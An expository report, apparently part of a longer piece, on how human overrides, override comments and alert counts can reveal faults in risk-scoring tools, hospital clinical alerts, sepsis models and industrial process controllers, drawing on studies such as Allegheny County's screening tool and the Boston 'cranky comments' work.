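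Workers rarely compensated for scores that were too high. Across all reports, an overestimated score lowered the chance of a screen-in by only about 4 percentage points. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly, and that scores that are too high may be harder to recognise.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in which users corrected errors in the opposite direction. In Maryland courts, people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. A single value of *h* can therefore be misleading, because users may catch most errors of one kind and almost none of another. A deployer who measures *h* on a mixture of the two will overestimate how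 well the override rate reflects the kind that users miss.

Users are also more likely to react when an output is striking. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If caseworkers ignore a score of 11, they will probably not notice that it should have been 14.

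### Why the corrections raised no alarm

According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until 1 February 2019, two and a half years after the tool launched, and call workers were unaware of it. The county confirmed to the Associated Press that for more than two years workers had sometimes seen wrong scores (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). Workers had thus limited the damage in many individual cases without alerting anyone to the cause.

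The county discovered the fault, but how it did so is unclear. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) discusses the tool's technical problems at length without naming this fault or explaining how anyone found it. One of those problems may be related. Some variables searched database tables that the data reached only later, instead of the temporary tables that held it during a call. Such a search could easily return zero for a family with a long history, although the county doesn't connect this problem to the fault.

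The override log was a poor place to look for this fault. The county documented and reviewed overrides of mandatory flags, but lower scores came with no recommendation at the time. If the tool gave a high-risk family a 12 and the worker screened the report in anyway, the worker had corrected an error, but there was no override to log. Most corrections were of this kind because most wrong scores were too low.

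Overrides of the mandatory flags that did appear weren't much help in detecting errors either. Workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the wrong ones, so *h* was only about 9 points higher than *f*. At those rates, an increase in the share of wrong flags from 5% to 25% would have raised the override rate by only about two points. Cheng and Chouldechova's data contain 1,494 flagged reports over 20 months, or about 75 a month. With so few reports, a monthly override rate commonly varies by five or six points by chance.

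The fault may also have been there from the first day, which would have left the county without a fault-free baseline.

The county knew that workers often overrode the tool. While the first version was in use, from August 2016 to November 2018, staff screened in only 61% of the reports with a mandatory score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributed this partly to the types of cases. Many of the children were older, and the allegations didn't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. Hospital data showed that these children did have a higher risk of serious injury, so the county had good reason to think many of the overrides were mistaken, and it considered pressing staff harder to follow the score. That explanation may have been right for most overrides, but a deployer who explains a high override rate this way has little reason to search the log for a technical fault.

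The fault could also have made workers look biased to an analyst who compared their decisions with the displayed scores. At the same displayed score, workers screened in reports about Black children about 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children. But scores for white children were more likely to be too high. The difference almost disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether each score was too high, too low or correct.

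### What the workers reported

Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed the call workers in early 2017, about two years before the fix, and 18 of the 21 responded. Fifteen said they had at least occasionally seen scores that seemed inaccurate. Nine said they told a supervisor about such scores, and one said they contacted the technology staff.

This could have been an early warning, but even a sound model gives some scores that look wrong, and the survey doesn't link these scores to the fault. Workers also doubted the tool for other reasons, such as that it did not account for services already helping a family. Half of the workers were confident in the tool's ability to assess risk.

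The reports also seem to have gone mostly to people who couldn't diagnose the problem. A supervisor who hears that one score looks too low can help decide that case, but would need to compare many such cases with the model's inputs to discover a broken database query.

In November 2016, three months after launch, the county corrected two faults that were easier to notice. A few workers had raised concerns about scores for reports in which a person's identification number appeared twice, and the tool sometimes failed to produce a score when a number was missing. Workers can easily describe a missing score or a duplicated person to a technician, whereas a score that is three points too low looks like a difference of opinion.

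Workers' doubts also contributed to a change in the model's design. The part of the model that predicted whether a child would be reported again often gave high scores to children in custody disputes, where relatives may call the hotline repeatedly. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that workers increasingly felt that high scores from this part didn't match the cases they thought worth investigating. A comparison with hospital records of children's injuries also suggested that it added nothing to the prediction of removal from home, and the second version of the tool omitted it. Vaithianathan and colleagues don't establish whether the workers' distrust or the comparison came first.

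Frontline staff can also stop using a tool as intended without telling anyone. In late 2017, when the hotline was short-staffed and calls had increased, workers began sorting reports into piles by how serious they seemed before running the score. A week or two later, some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. Frontline managers didn't report the problem, and the county later wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all".

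The county concluded that it needed better automatic monitoring. Until then, analysts had to spot unexpected data changes by hand, even though the categories for mental health diagnoses had changed so much that the model's old weights no longer fit them. In 2019, the county was developing software to track the model's inputs and send alerts when they changed significantly.

Software like this could probably have found the zeros much sooner than users or analysts did. It could have compared how often each input was zero in deployment with how often it was zero in the historical data, and the worst-affected inputs would have shown a large difference. Some alarms would have been false, because records are less complete during a call than they are years later. But each alarm would have given a technician a specific input to check, which no worker's complaint about a single family could do.

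### Automation bias

The Allegheny workers often resisted wrong scores, but other users are much more likely to accept a machine's wrong output. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error caused by this automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on pilots in highly automated cockpits, who can come to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make the bias worse, while having to justify a decision to others reduces it.

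*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested the effect on radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, they read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The table gives the average share of images they categorised correctly.

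| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was right, any different answer counted as overriding a right output, which puts *f* at about 20% in all three groups. The experiment gives only a minimum for *h*, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then pick another wrong category. Still, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others. If this holds in practice, a deployer could learn more from their overrides alone than from those of all radiologists combined.

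Experience was important for the radiologists but apparently not for the call workers. This may be because the radiologists had to find the error in the same image the AI had supposedly read, which takes skill. The call workers had a separate source of information, and even a new employee can see that a family has a long history with the county.

The experiment used few radiologists, especially in the most experienced group. Also, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which would be a very high error rate for a product in use. Frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual, in which case they would catch even fewer errors in ordinary work. But they may also take more care with real patients than in an experiment, so it isn't clear whether the experiment overstates or understates how many errors they would catch in practice.

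### Loss of skill

Users who can catch a model's errors today may lose that ability if the model does most of the work. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. Doctors there still did some procedures without the AI, and the study compared these with procedures from the three months before it arrived. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

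If the AI caused this drop, it did so within months and in experienced doctors. But the study was observational, and critics pointed out that other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients who had unaided procedures may also have differed between the two periods.

The study didn't measure whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, but a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone will probably also notice fewer of those the AI misses. If so, *h* in the formula would fall slowly over months or years, and the override rate would become less sensitive to faults without any visible change.

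The Allegheny follow-up provides some evidence that workers don't always need experience of doing a job without a tool to notice the tool's errors. Junior workers there had never done the job without it, yet they compensated for low scores as well as their senior colleagues did. They still had to listen to the caller and search the records themselves, so the tool may not have replaced the part of the job that teaches people to recognise risk.

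### Algorithm aversion

Users can also raise a false alarm by rejecting a model that works. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's when predicting outcomes such as how well business school students would perform. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even though it was more accurate than they were.

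Algorithm aversion raises *f*, the share of right outputs that users override. In the earlier example, 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, and users override 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. If they override 35% of right outputs after a well-publicised mistake, the overall override rate rises from 24% to 37.5%. A deployer who still assumes that *f* is 20% would calculate that 44% of the model's outputs are wrong, more than four times the true share.

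The kind of task may affect which bias a deployer should expect. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias have mostly involved diagnostic tasks, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly involved forecasts, such as predictions of sales or people's behaviour. Even the best forecasting model will often be wrong, so users have many chances to see it fail and may blame it for errors nobody could have avoided.

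Aversion may also depend on how much control users have. Cheng and Chouldechova cite a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people relied more on a model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. This makes override rates harder to interpret. Letting users adjust outputs may make them more willing to use the model, but it will also raise the recorded override rate if the software counts every small adjustment as an override.

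### When agreement rises

A falling override rate is as ambiguous as a rising one. FAMOS, a 2026 study of AI at two NHS trusts, found that clinicians at one site agreed with the AI more over time, and warned that this could reflect either automation bias or justified trust.

The formula shows why the agreement rate alone can't settle the question. Suppose again that 10% of outputs are wrong and that the override rate falls from 24% to 20%. This would happen if clinicians learned to recognise more of the AI's right outputs and overrode 16% of those outputs instead of 20%. It would also happen if they caught only 20% of the wrong outputs instead of 60%. Because wrong outputs are rare, a large loss of vigilance lowers the override rate about as much as a small gain in justified trust.

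A hospital could estimate how often clinicians miss wrong outputs by asking experts who haven't seen the AI's answers to review some of the cases in which clinicians agreed with it. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and clinicians accept all the correct ones. If they catch 60% of the wrong outputs, about 4% of the accepted outputs will be wrong. If they catch only 20%, about 9% will be wrong. The hospital would need to review several hundred accepted outputs to be reasonably sure of the difference.

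## Overrides and comments on clinical alerts in hospitals

Hospitals record many overrides. At the two Saudi hospitals, doctors overrode 4.2 million medication alerts in about two and a half years. Researchers can compare an overridden alert with the patient's chart to judge whether the clinician was right to dismiss it and whether the alert was faulty.

### How an alert fires

An alert usually starts with an event in the electronic health record, such as a doctor opening a patient's chart or ordering a drug. The software checks the patient's data against a set of conditions. The thyroid reminder at Brigham and Women's suggested a thyroid test if the patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. Wright and colleagues note that the same alert could fire several times during a single visit, because the software repeated the check whenever a new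 user opened the chart or somebody changed it.

Some alerts appear on the screen without interrupting the clinician, while interruptive alerts open a window that the clinician has to deal with before continuing. At the Saudi hospitals, a doctor who received a medication alert could cancel the order, change it, or override the alert. A doctor who overrode it had to pick a reason from a menu and then saw a prompt for free text.

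The record of a dismissed alert can be brief. For the Boston study of override comments, Aaron and colleagues extracted the rule's number and description, the date, and the clinician's comment if there was one. They had to check the patient's chart to find out whether the alert was right.

Most of the alerts in these studies come from hand-written rules, but the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, is a learned model. Findings about rules also apply to learned models when the fault lies outside the model, because a changed drug code, a broken data feed or an alert sent to the wrong person can cause problems with either. They apply less well when the fault is in the model, because one mistaken sepsis warning is much weaker evidence of a fault than one alert that contradicts its rule.

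### Override rates near the ceiling

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also assessed the overrides and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

A high override rate doesn't show whether clinicians are right. Two of the studies reported overrides of drug interaction alerts in intensive care units. In one, clinicians overrode about 87% of the alerts, and reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate. In the other, clinicians overrode about 92%, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override, so some of this difference may come from the reviewers and not the clinicians.

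A doctor can also be right to override a correct alert, for example when prescribing two interacting drugs and planning to watch for side effects. The most common reasons for overrides in the review were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, two clinical pharmacists examined 307 of the Saudi overrides. They judged that 246 of the alerts had followed their rules and that doctors had been right to override 244, so at least 183 alerts were both correct under the rules and rightly overridden.

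Some overrides are dangerous. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

The number of alerts helps explain why clinicians dismiss so many. The Saudi system produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient. About 80% of all its alerts were for duplicate drugs, which a doctor could trigger just by combining warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose.

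When clinicians already override nearly every alert, a new fault can barely raise the override rate. Suppose a rule produces 1,000 alerts a week and clinicians override 950 of them. A fault then adds 500 wrong alerts, all of which clinicians override. The override rate rises from 95% to 96.7%, which is hard to tell from normal variation. If clinicians had overridden only half of the original alerts, the same fault would have raised the rate from 50% to 66.7%. In the first case, *f* in the override-rate formula is so close to 100% that *h* can hardly exceed it.

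The number of alerts rises by half in both cases, so a simple count would reveal the fault more clearly than the override rate.

### Screening 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic researchers ran into this limit in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, when they looked for problems among about 1,500 interruptive alerts that fired between January and June 2023. They counted how often clinicians dismissed each alert without acting during hospital visits, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They then ranked the alerts by number of dismissals and looked for any whose frequency had changed by at least a factor of two.

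Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had been stable and had an average override rate of 95.0%. The other three had become much more frequent, but their average override rate was 95.3%. The override rate was therefore almost no help in identifying which alerts had changed.

A panel of more than 30 specialists reviewed the eight stable alerts. It blamed poor design for three and overlapping workflows for one. For example, a reminder to verify a patient's home medications fired if a doctor started the process before the pharmacist had finished. The hospital needed the other four to comply with regulations, even though clinicians dismissed them at least 86% of the time.

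The researchers investigated one of the three rising alerts in detail. It warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Its frequency rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no logic errors or software changes. But the clinic had recently stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and the alert was reaching bedside nurses who thought that monitoring isolation rules was the infection control team's job. Many of the nurses were also new. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff.

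The paper uses "malfunction" for any undesired output, so its results don't show how many of the 1,500 alerts behaved contrary to their design. The one alert that the team investigated fully was working as designed. Its problem was closer to drift, because hospital practice had changed while the rule stayed the same. The overrides were still a sign of a real problem, but the researchers had to interview staff to learn what it was.

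### The "cranky comments" study

Free-text comments can explain what is wrong with an alert. Partners HealthCare kept them for audits. A student's chance discovery prompted a systematic search for faulty alerts.

Aaron and colleagues then collected the comments from 30 May 2015 to 20 March 2017. During that time, 282 rules fired, and 120 of them received at least ten comments each, for a total of 36,369 comments. For each of the 120 rules, a reviewer compared a random sample of up to 50 comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

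The reviewer classified a rule as broken if at least one alert had contradicted the rule's stated logic, and as improvable if the rule had followed its logic but the logic ignored important information in the chart. After a second reviewer checked the results, the count was 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 sound ones. The 75 faulty rules made up 27% of all the rules in use, and the true share may be higher because nobody checked the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

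A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well nearly all the time. Because the researchers didn't examine the rules with few comments, they couldn't show that rules with many comments are more likely to be faulty.

They also tested three ways to decide which of the 120 rules to investigate first. One ranked rules by the number of comments per alert. Another ranked them by the share of their comments that matched a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested anger or a fault. The third used a classifier, trained on comments that a person had labelled, to estimate the share of comments worth investigating.

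| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.487 |
| Angry-word list | 16 | 0.723 |
| Trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20.

The number of comments was no better a guide than chance, probably because clinicians also use the comment box for ordinary clinical information. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, sorted 200 comments from the same hospital network and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. About a third gave a clinical reason for the override, such as "Patient discharging today", or showed that the user had accepted the alert.

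The angry-word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work, but it might do worse elsewhere because the researchers built it from the same comments they tested it on. They also used the comments to find the faults, so they were more likely to discover a fault if somebody had complained about it clearly. Partners decided that its staff could read every comment because the comments averaged only 25 characters. The team that maintains the alerts began receiving a daily email of all the comments, with the cranky ones highlighted.

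### The potassium and digoxin alert

One of the broken rules concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous for patients with low potassium. It was supposed to fire if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or if the patient hadn't had a potassium test in the past 90 days. Clinicians objected with comments such as "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" and "no potassium on file, but there was a K done!" (K is the chemical symbol for potassium.)

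These comments suggested that the rule was missing or misreading some test results. Aaron and colleagues found that the potassium field sometimes contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that red blood cells in the sample had burst and made the result unreliable. The rule was designed for numbers and fired when the field contained text, even if the patient's potassium had not been low.

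After the hospital changed the rule to fire only for a numeric result below 3.0, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week, so about half of the original alerts may have been false. But if the paper describes the change completely, the new rule also stopped reminding clinicians about patients with no recent test, and some of those reminders may have been useful.

The override rate would probably not have revealed this fault. If clinicians had overridden 90% of the 474 alerts that remained after the fix and all of the 503 that disappeared, the overall rate would have been about 95%, which is common for medication alerts. The number of alerts wouldn't have looked unusual either if the fault had been there from the start.

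A learned model could make a similar mistake if its input contained "hemolyzed" instead of a number. But clinicians who saw only a risk score would struggle to trace the error to potassium, so their comments would be less useful to an engineer.

Sometimes a comment reveals a real fault, but fixing it makes little practical difference. A reminder to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, drew the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Patients who use the eye drops don't need the blood test, so the team excluded them, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly.

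### Unusable comments and same-day reading

Comments help only if clinicians write something meaningful. At the Saudi hospitals, 68% of the free-text reasons were meaningless characters, and the readable ones included "DR DECISOON" and "allowed by doctor". The menu options were hardly more informative, since the most common choice, at 43% of overrides, was "physician approved override".

Some clinicians dismiss alerts without reading them. Rubins and colleagues noticed that some users had typed their passwords into the comment box, perhaps because they thought the alert was asking them to sign in. The researchers had to add a filter to keep likely passwords out of the emails to their team.

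Rubins and colleagues also describe what can happen when somebody reads feedback promptly. Both health systems added three faces to their alerts, from smiling to frowning, and users can click one to send a comment straight to the team responsible. At one site, staff were preparing a document about an alert for surgical patients on monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetics. To make a screenshot easier to take, they changed the alert to fire for every adult, and this version accidentally went into live use.

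Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours of its release. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day after the fix. Help desk reports reached the team later. An automatic count would also have caught such a large increase, but it would have had to run about every hour to be as fast.

A single comment can be enough to reveal a faulty alert. One alert warned before heart surgery that a patient had not received a beta blocker, and a user replied that the patient had. The team then found that its list of beta blockers left out carvedilol, which had also caused problems in the earlier Boston alert. After the team added the drug, the alert fired 97% less often.

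Users may also complain because they don't understand an alert. When one of the sites introduced rule-based sepsis alerts, clinicians kept objecting that their patients didn't have sepsis. The team decided that the main problem was a lack of explanation, so it added to each alert the vital signs and test results that had triggered it. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians seemed to find them better.

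Small faults can take much longer to attract a comment. At Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners), users left override comments on only 1.8% of 21 million alerts. At that rate, a fault that produced ten wrong alerts a week would draw one comment every five or six weeks. Clinicians may comment more often when an alert is clearly wrong, but somebody still has to recognise the comment as a sign of a fault.

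Language models could make reading the comments easier. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes how researchers at Vanderbilt used one to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. They first removed single-character comments, replies such as "ok" and apparent passwords.

### How malfunctions are discovered

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) covers 68 malfunctions from 14 US health care sites and records how people discovered each one.

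| Method of discovery | Malfunctions |
|---|---|
| User report | 37 |
| Review of alert volumes | 17 |
| Review of override comments | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Other | 4 |

User reports were the most common way of finding faults, but the figures depend partly on where the researchers looked. The largest group of cases came from interviews with hospital staff, who could only describe faults that somebody had noticed. To find unknown faults, the researchers also examined alert volumes from four organisations and override comments from one. If they had searched more records, user reports would probably have accounted for a smaller share.

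User reports can also be slow. Wright and colleagues were concerned that hospitals relied on them so heavily and argued that good monitoring should find malfunctions "far sooner than users typically report them". In one of their cases, a connection to an outside service failed, and an alert about imaging orders stopped appearing for four days. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor caught the failure because the alert had gone from more than 1,000 firings a day to none.

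*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in an alert for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The team traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and chart reviews. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert for the same condition, the 98 free-text comments were more revealing than the reasons doctors chose from the menu. Some doctors wrote that they disagreed with the recommendation or that the alert disrupted their work.

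The four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's, from the earlier case series by Wright and colleagues, lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Cause | Effect | Duration | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software upgrade | Extra alerts of many kinds | A few days | Many users reported it immediately |
| Faulty drug classification service | Extra aspirin alerts | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |
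| Mistaken edit to lead screening rule | Missing alerts | 850 days | Researchers saw a gap in alert volumes |
| New code for amiodarone | Missing alerts | Over three years | A researcher noticed during a demonstration |

The two faults that produced extra alerts ended within three weeks, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted for years, though four cases from one hospital can't establish typical durations. When the lead reminders for two-year-olds stopped, doctors still regularly saw those for children aged one, three and four, which helps to explain why missing alerts are so hard to notice. The rule for two-year-olds began to work again in 2011, after somebody removed the faulty conditions. A doctor's complaint might have prompted the repair, but the hospital's change log has no entry for it.

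The amiodarone fault was hard to see even in a graph. It affected only new patients, and the reminder applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones.

### Finding faults by counting alerts

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, used alert volumes to look for malfunctions at Oregon Health and Science University in Portland. They examined graphs of 226 rules over five years and identified 21 with suspicious patterns. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had previously identified. Eight of the other patterns were normal, and they couldn't explain the remaining nine.

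Three of the malfunctions reduced or stopped alerts. For example, staff switched off a flu vaccination alert after each flu season and twice forgot to switch it back on. In the fourth, alerts about heart disease drugs at least doubled from about 200 a month after somebody edited the list of drugs in the rule. Users are usually more likely to report extra alerts than missing ones, but this increase may have been too small for any one doctor to notice.

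The researchers also tested control charts, which raise an alarm when a count moves too far from its usual level. One rule raised an alarm for a single count more than three standard deviations from the average, and another for at least eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. With monthly counts, the first rule can raise an alarm after one month, but the second needs eight.

Control charts need a stable period for comparison, so they could be used for only 154 of the 226 rules. They flagged 62 rules, including 18 of the 19 suspicious ones among those 154. The researchers didn't investigate the other 44, so the false alarm rate is unknown. An analyst using the charts would have had to check dozens of rules to find a few confirmed malfunctions.

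Counting alerts can miss a rule that was broken from the start, because there are no earlier correct counts to compare against. Of the 68 malfunctions in the collection from 14 sites, 37 were present from the first day of use. Override comments can reveal such a rule if it produces wrong alerts, as Aaron and colleagues point out, but nobody can comment on an alert that doesn't appear. Reading comments and counting alerts complement each other, and Mass General Brigham does both. Neither method is likely to catch a rule that has always failed to fire for some of the patients who need it.

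### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a machine learning model from the health record company Epic. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the pause came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

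The pandemic may have made the model less accurate by changing the mix of patients. Or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for the staff to handle. During the first wave, more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 needed a transfer to intensive care or died, which means many were dangerously ill. The nurses' complaints alone were not enough to show which explanation was right.

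The complaints were still a useful early warning, because they led the hospital to act within a month. To measure the model's accuracy, reviewers would have had to establish which patients had sepsis. An automatic count could have revealed an increase in alerts just as quickly, but not that nurses were struggling to respond. The drawback of the pause was that it stopped any correct warnings along with the false ones.

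Epic later updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, so it was good at ranking patients by risk. But staff had to handle many alerts, and only a small share of them were correct.

A model can rank patients well and still produce mostly false alarms if sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 40 of them along with 10% of the other 950. That makes 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about 30% are correct. Nurses would have good reason to complain about the false alarms even if the model worked as well as it did at first. Steady complaints are therefore weak evidence that a model has got worse. A sudden increase, like the one in Michigan, is a better reason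 to investigate.

There is much less evidence about how clinicians override learned models than about how they override rules. Rubins and colleagues left predictive models out of their study because the two health systems did not yet have equivalent ways to collect feedback on them. Some radiologists can accept or reject an AI result with a button, but a nurse who distrusts a risk score may have no similar way to record that distrust. The 2025 Mayo Clinic and kidney disease alert studies also concern rules, so they don't show whether comments would reveal faults in a learned model as well as they did in Boston.

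Clinicians' responses to false alarms can also make a model less useful. Many hospitals allow staff to mute sepsis alerts for a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated this with version 2 of Epic's model in one regional health system, and the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay. If a nurse mutes the alerts then, later warnings don't appear when they are needed most. A hospital that evaluated only the model's raw scores would miss this problem, and nurses would be unlikely to report it because they would not see the muted warnings.

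## Industrial operators who switch automatic control off

A plant operator who distrusts an automatic controller can switch it off, unlike a nurse who distrusts a risk score, and the control system usually logs the change. Oil refineries, chemical plants and paper mills have used such controllers for decades, and their engineers have long treated a controller that operators leave off as a sign of trouble.

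### Control loops and predictive control

A control loop keeps one measurement, such as a temperature, near a target called the setpoint. A sensor takes the measurement, and a controller compares it with the setpoint and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference, called the error. In automatic mode the controller moves the valve, while in manual mode the operator does. Nearly all controllers use a formula called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which responds to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

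Unlike PID, model predictive control (MPC) needs a model of the plant. Engineers build the model by making small changes to a running plant, such as adding steam, and recording how temperatures, pressures and product quality respond. The controller uses the model to predict how the plant will behave. It then calculates the most profitable adjustments that keep every measurement within its limits, and repeats the calculation with new measurements, often every minute. The adjustments are usually new setpoints for the PID controllers underneath, so a fault in one of those can make the MPC controller perform badly too.

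The model describes the plant as it was when the engineers ran their experiments. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) lists changes in feedstock, worn equipment and new operating strategies among the reasons MPC performance declines. Suppose the model predicts that 1% more steam will raise a temperature by 2°C, but deposits in a heat exchanger have reduced the true effect to 1.2°C. To raise the temperature by 6°C, the controller adds 3% more steam, but the temperature rises by only 3.6°C. The controller makes up the difference in later steps, so it looks slow to the operator rather than obviously wrong.

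A change in the market can have a similar effect. In *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), David Shook of Matrikon, which sells monitoring software, gives the example of a plant that used to run at full capacity and now runs at a lower rate to save money. The plant now operates against different limits, and the old model and settings may work poorly there.

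### Measuring how often operators take over

The most common measure of operators' use of a controller is its service factor, the share of time it is switched on. In CEP (2020), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Brian Sullivan explains how to calculate it from a week of minute-by-minute records. An engineer scores each minute 1 if the controller was in automatic mode and in use, and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. Sullivan considers a service factor above 90% good and one below 50% poor. He advises engineers looking for problems to start with the control loops that operators leave in manual, because operators "quickly lose patience with controllers that do not work well".

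The share of time in manual mode is a simpler measure, but it can understate how much operators have taken over, because a controller in automatic mode has no effect if the loop beneath it is in manual.

A high service factor can hide frequent interruptions. If an operator switches a controller off for one 12-hour night shift, its service factor for the week is still 93%. If operators take over for ten minutes at a time, 30 times in a week, the service factor is 97%. Counting mode changes per shift would reveal these short takeovers, but the count needs a baseline because operators routinely intervene. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (Desborough and Miller) estimates that operators make hundreds of changes to the control system in a shift, including new setpoints and limits as well as switches to manual.

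### What the surveys found

Desborough and Miller worked for Honeywell, which makes control systems. They describe a survey, first reported in 2000, of 26,000 PID controllers in many industries. It classed 36% as "open loop", meaning they had spent more than 30% of the time in manual mode or stuck at a limit. Not all of these were signs of distrust, since plants needed some only during startup and others were obsolete.

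A more recent survey found less manual operation. Dennis Nash (2020) reports in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* that 14% of controllers at 116 plants spent most of their time outside their normal mode. He compares this with a 1993 estimate of more than 30%, which he calls anecdotal. Operators may well use automatic control more than they used to, but the 116 plants were all customers of Nash's company, which sells monitoring software, and they may look after their controllers better than other plants do. The Honeywell figure isn't directly comparable either, because it used a lower threshold for time in manual and included controllers stuck at a limit.

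Shook reports that advanced process control, a broader term that usually means MPC, had an average uptime of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. He cites a 2002 trade article for both figures, so they are more than twenty years old.

A much gloomier figure appears in Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020), by Stephen Mayo, Russell Rhinehart and Sundararajan Madihally. They write that without regular maintenance of the models, plants switch off about 65% of advanced control projects in the second and third years. They cite Shook's article, a private communication and a 2008 report by ARC Advisory Group, an industry research firm. Shook's article doesn't contain the figure itself, but it does contain this breakdown:

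| Share of MPC applications | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Not stated | Fail within months |
| 40% | Inadequate, with no monitoring | Fail within about three years |
| 25% | Good, with no monitoring | Continue with reduced benefits |
| 10% | Adequate, with online monitoring | Deliver increased benefits |

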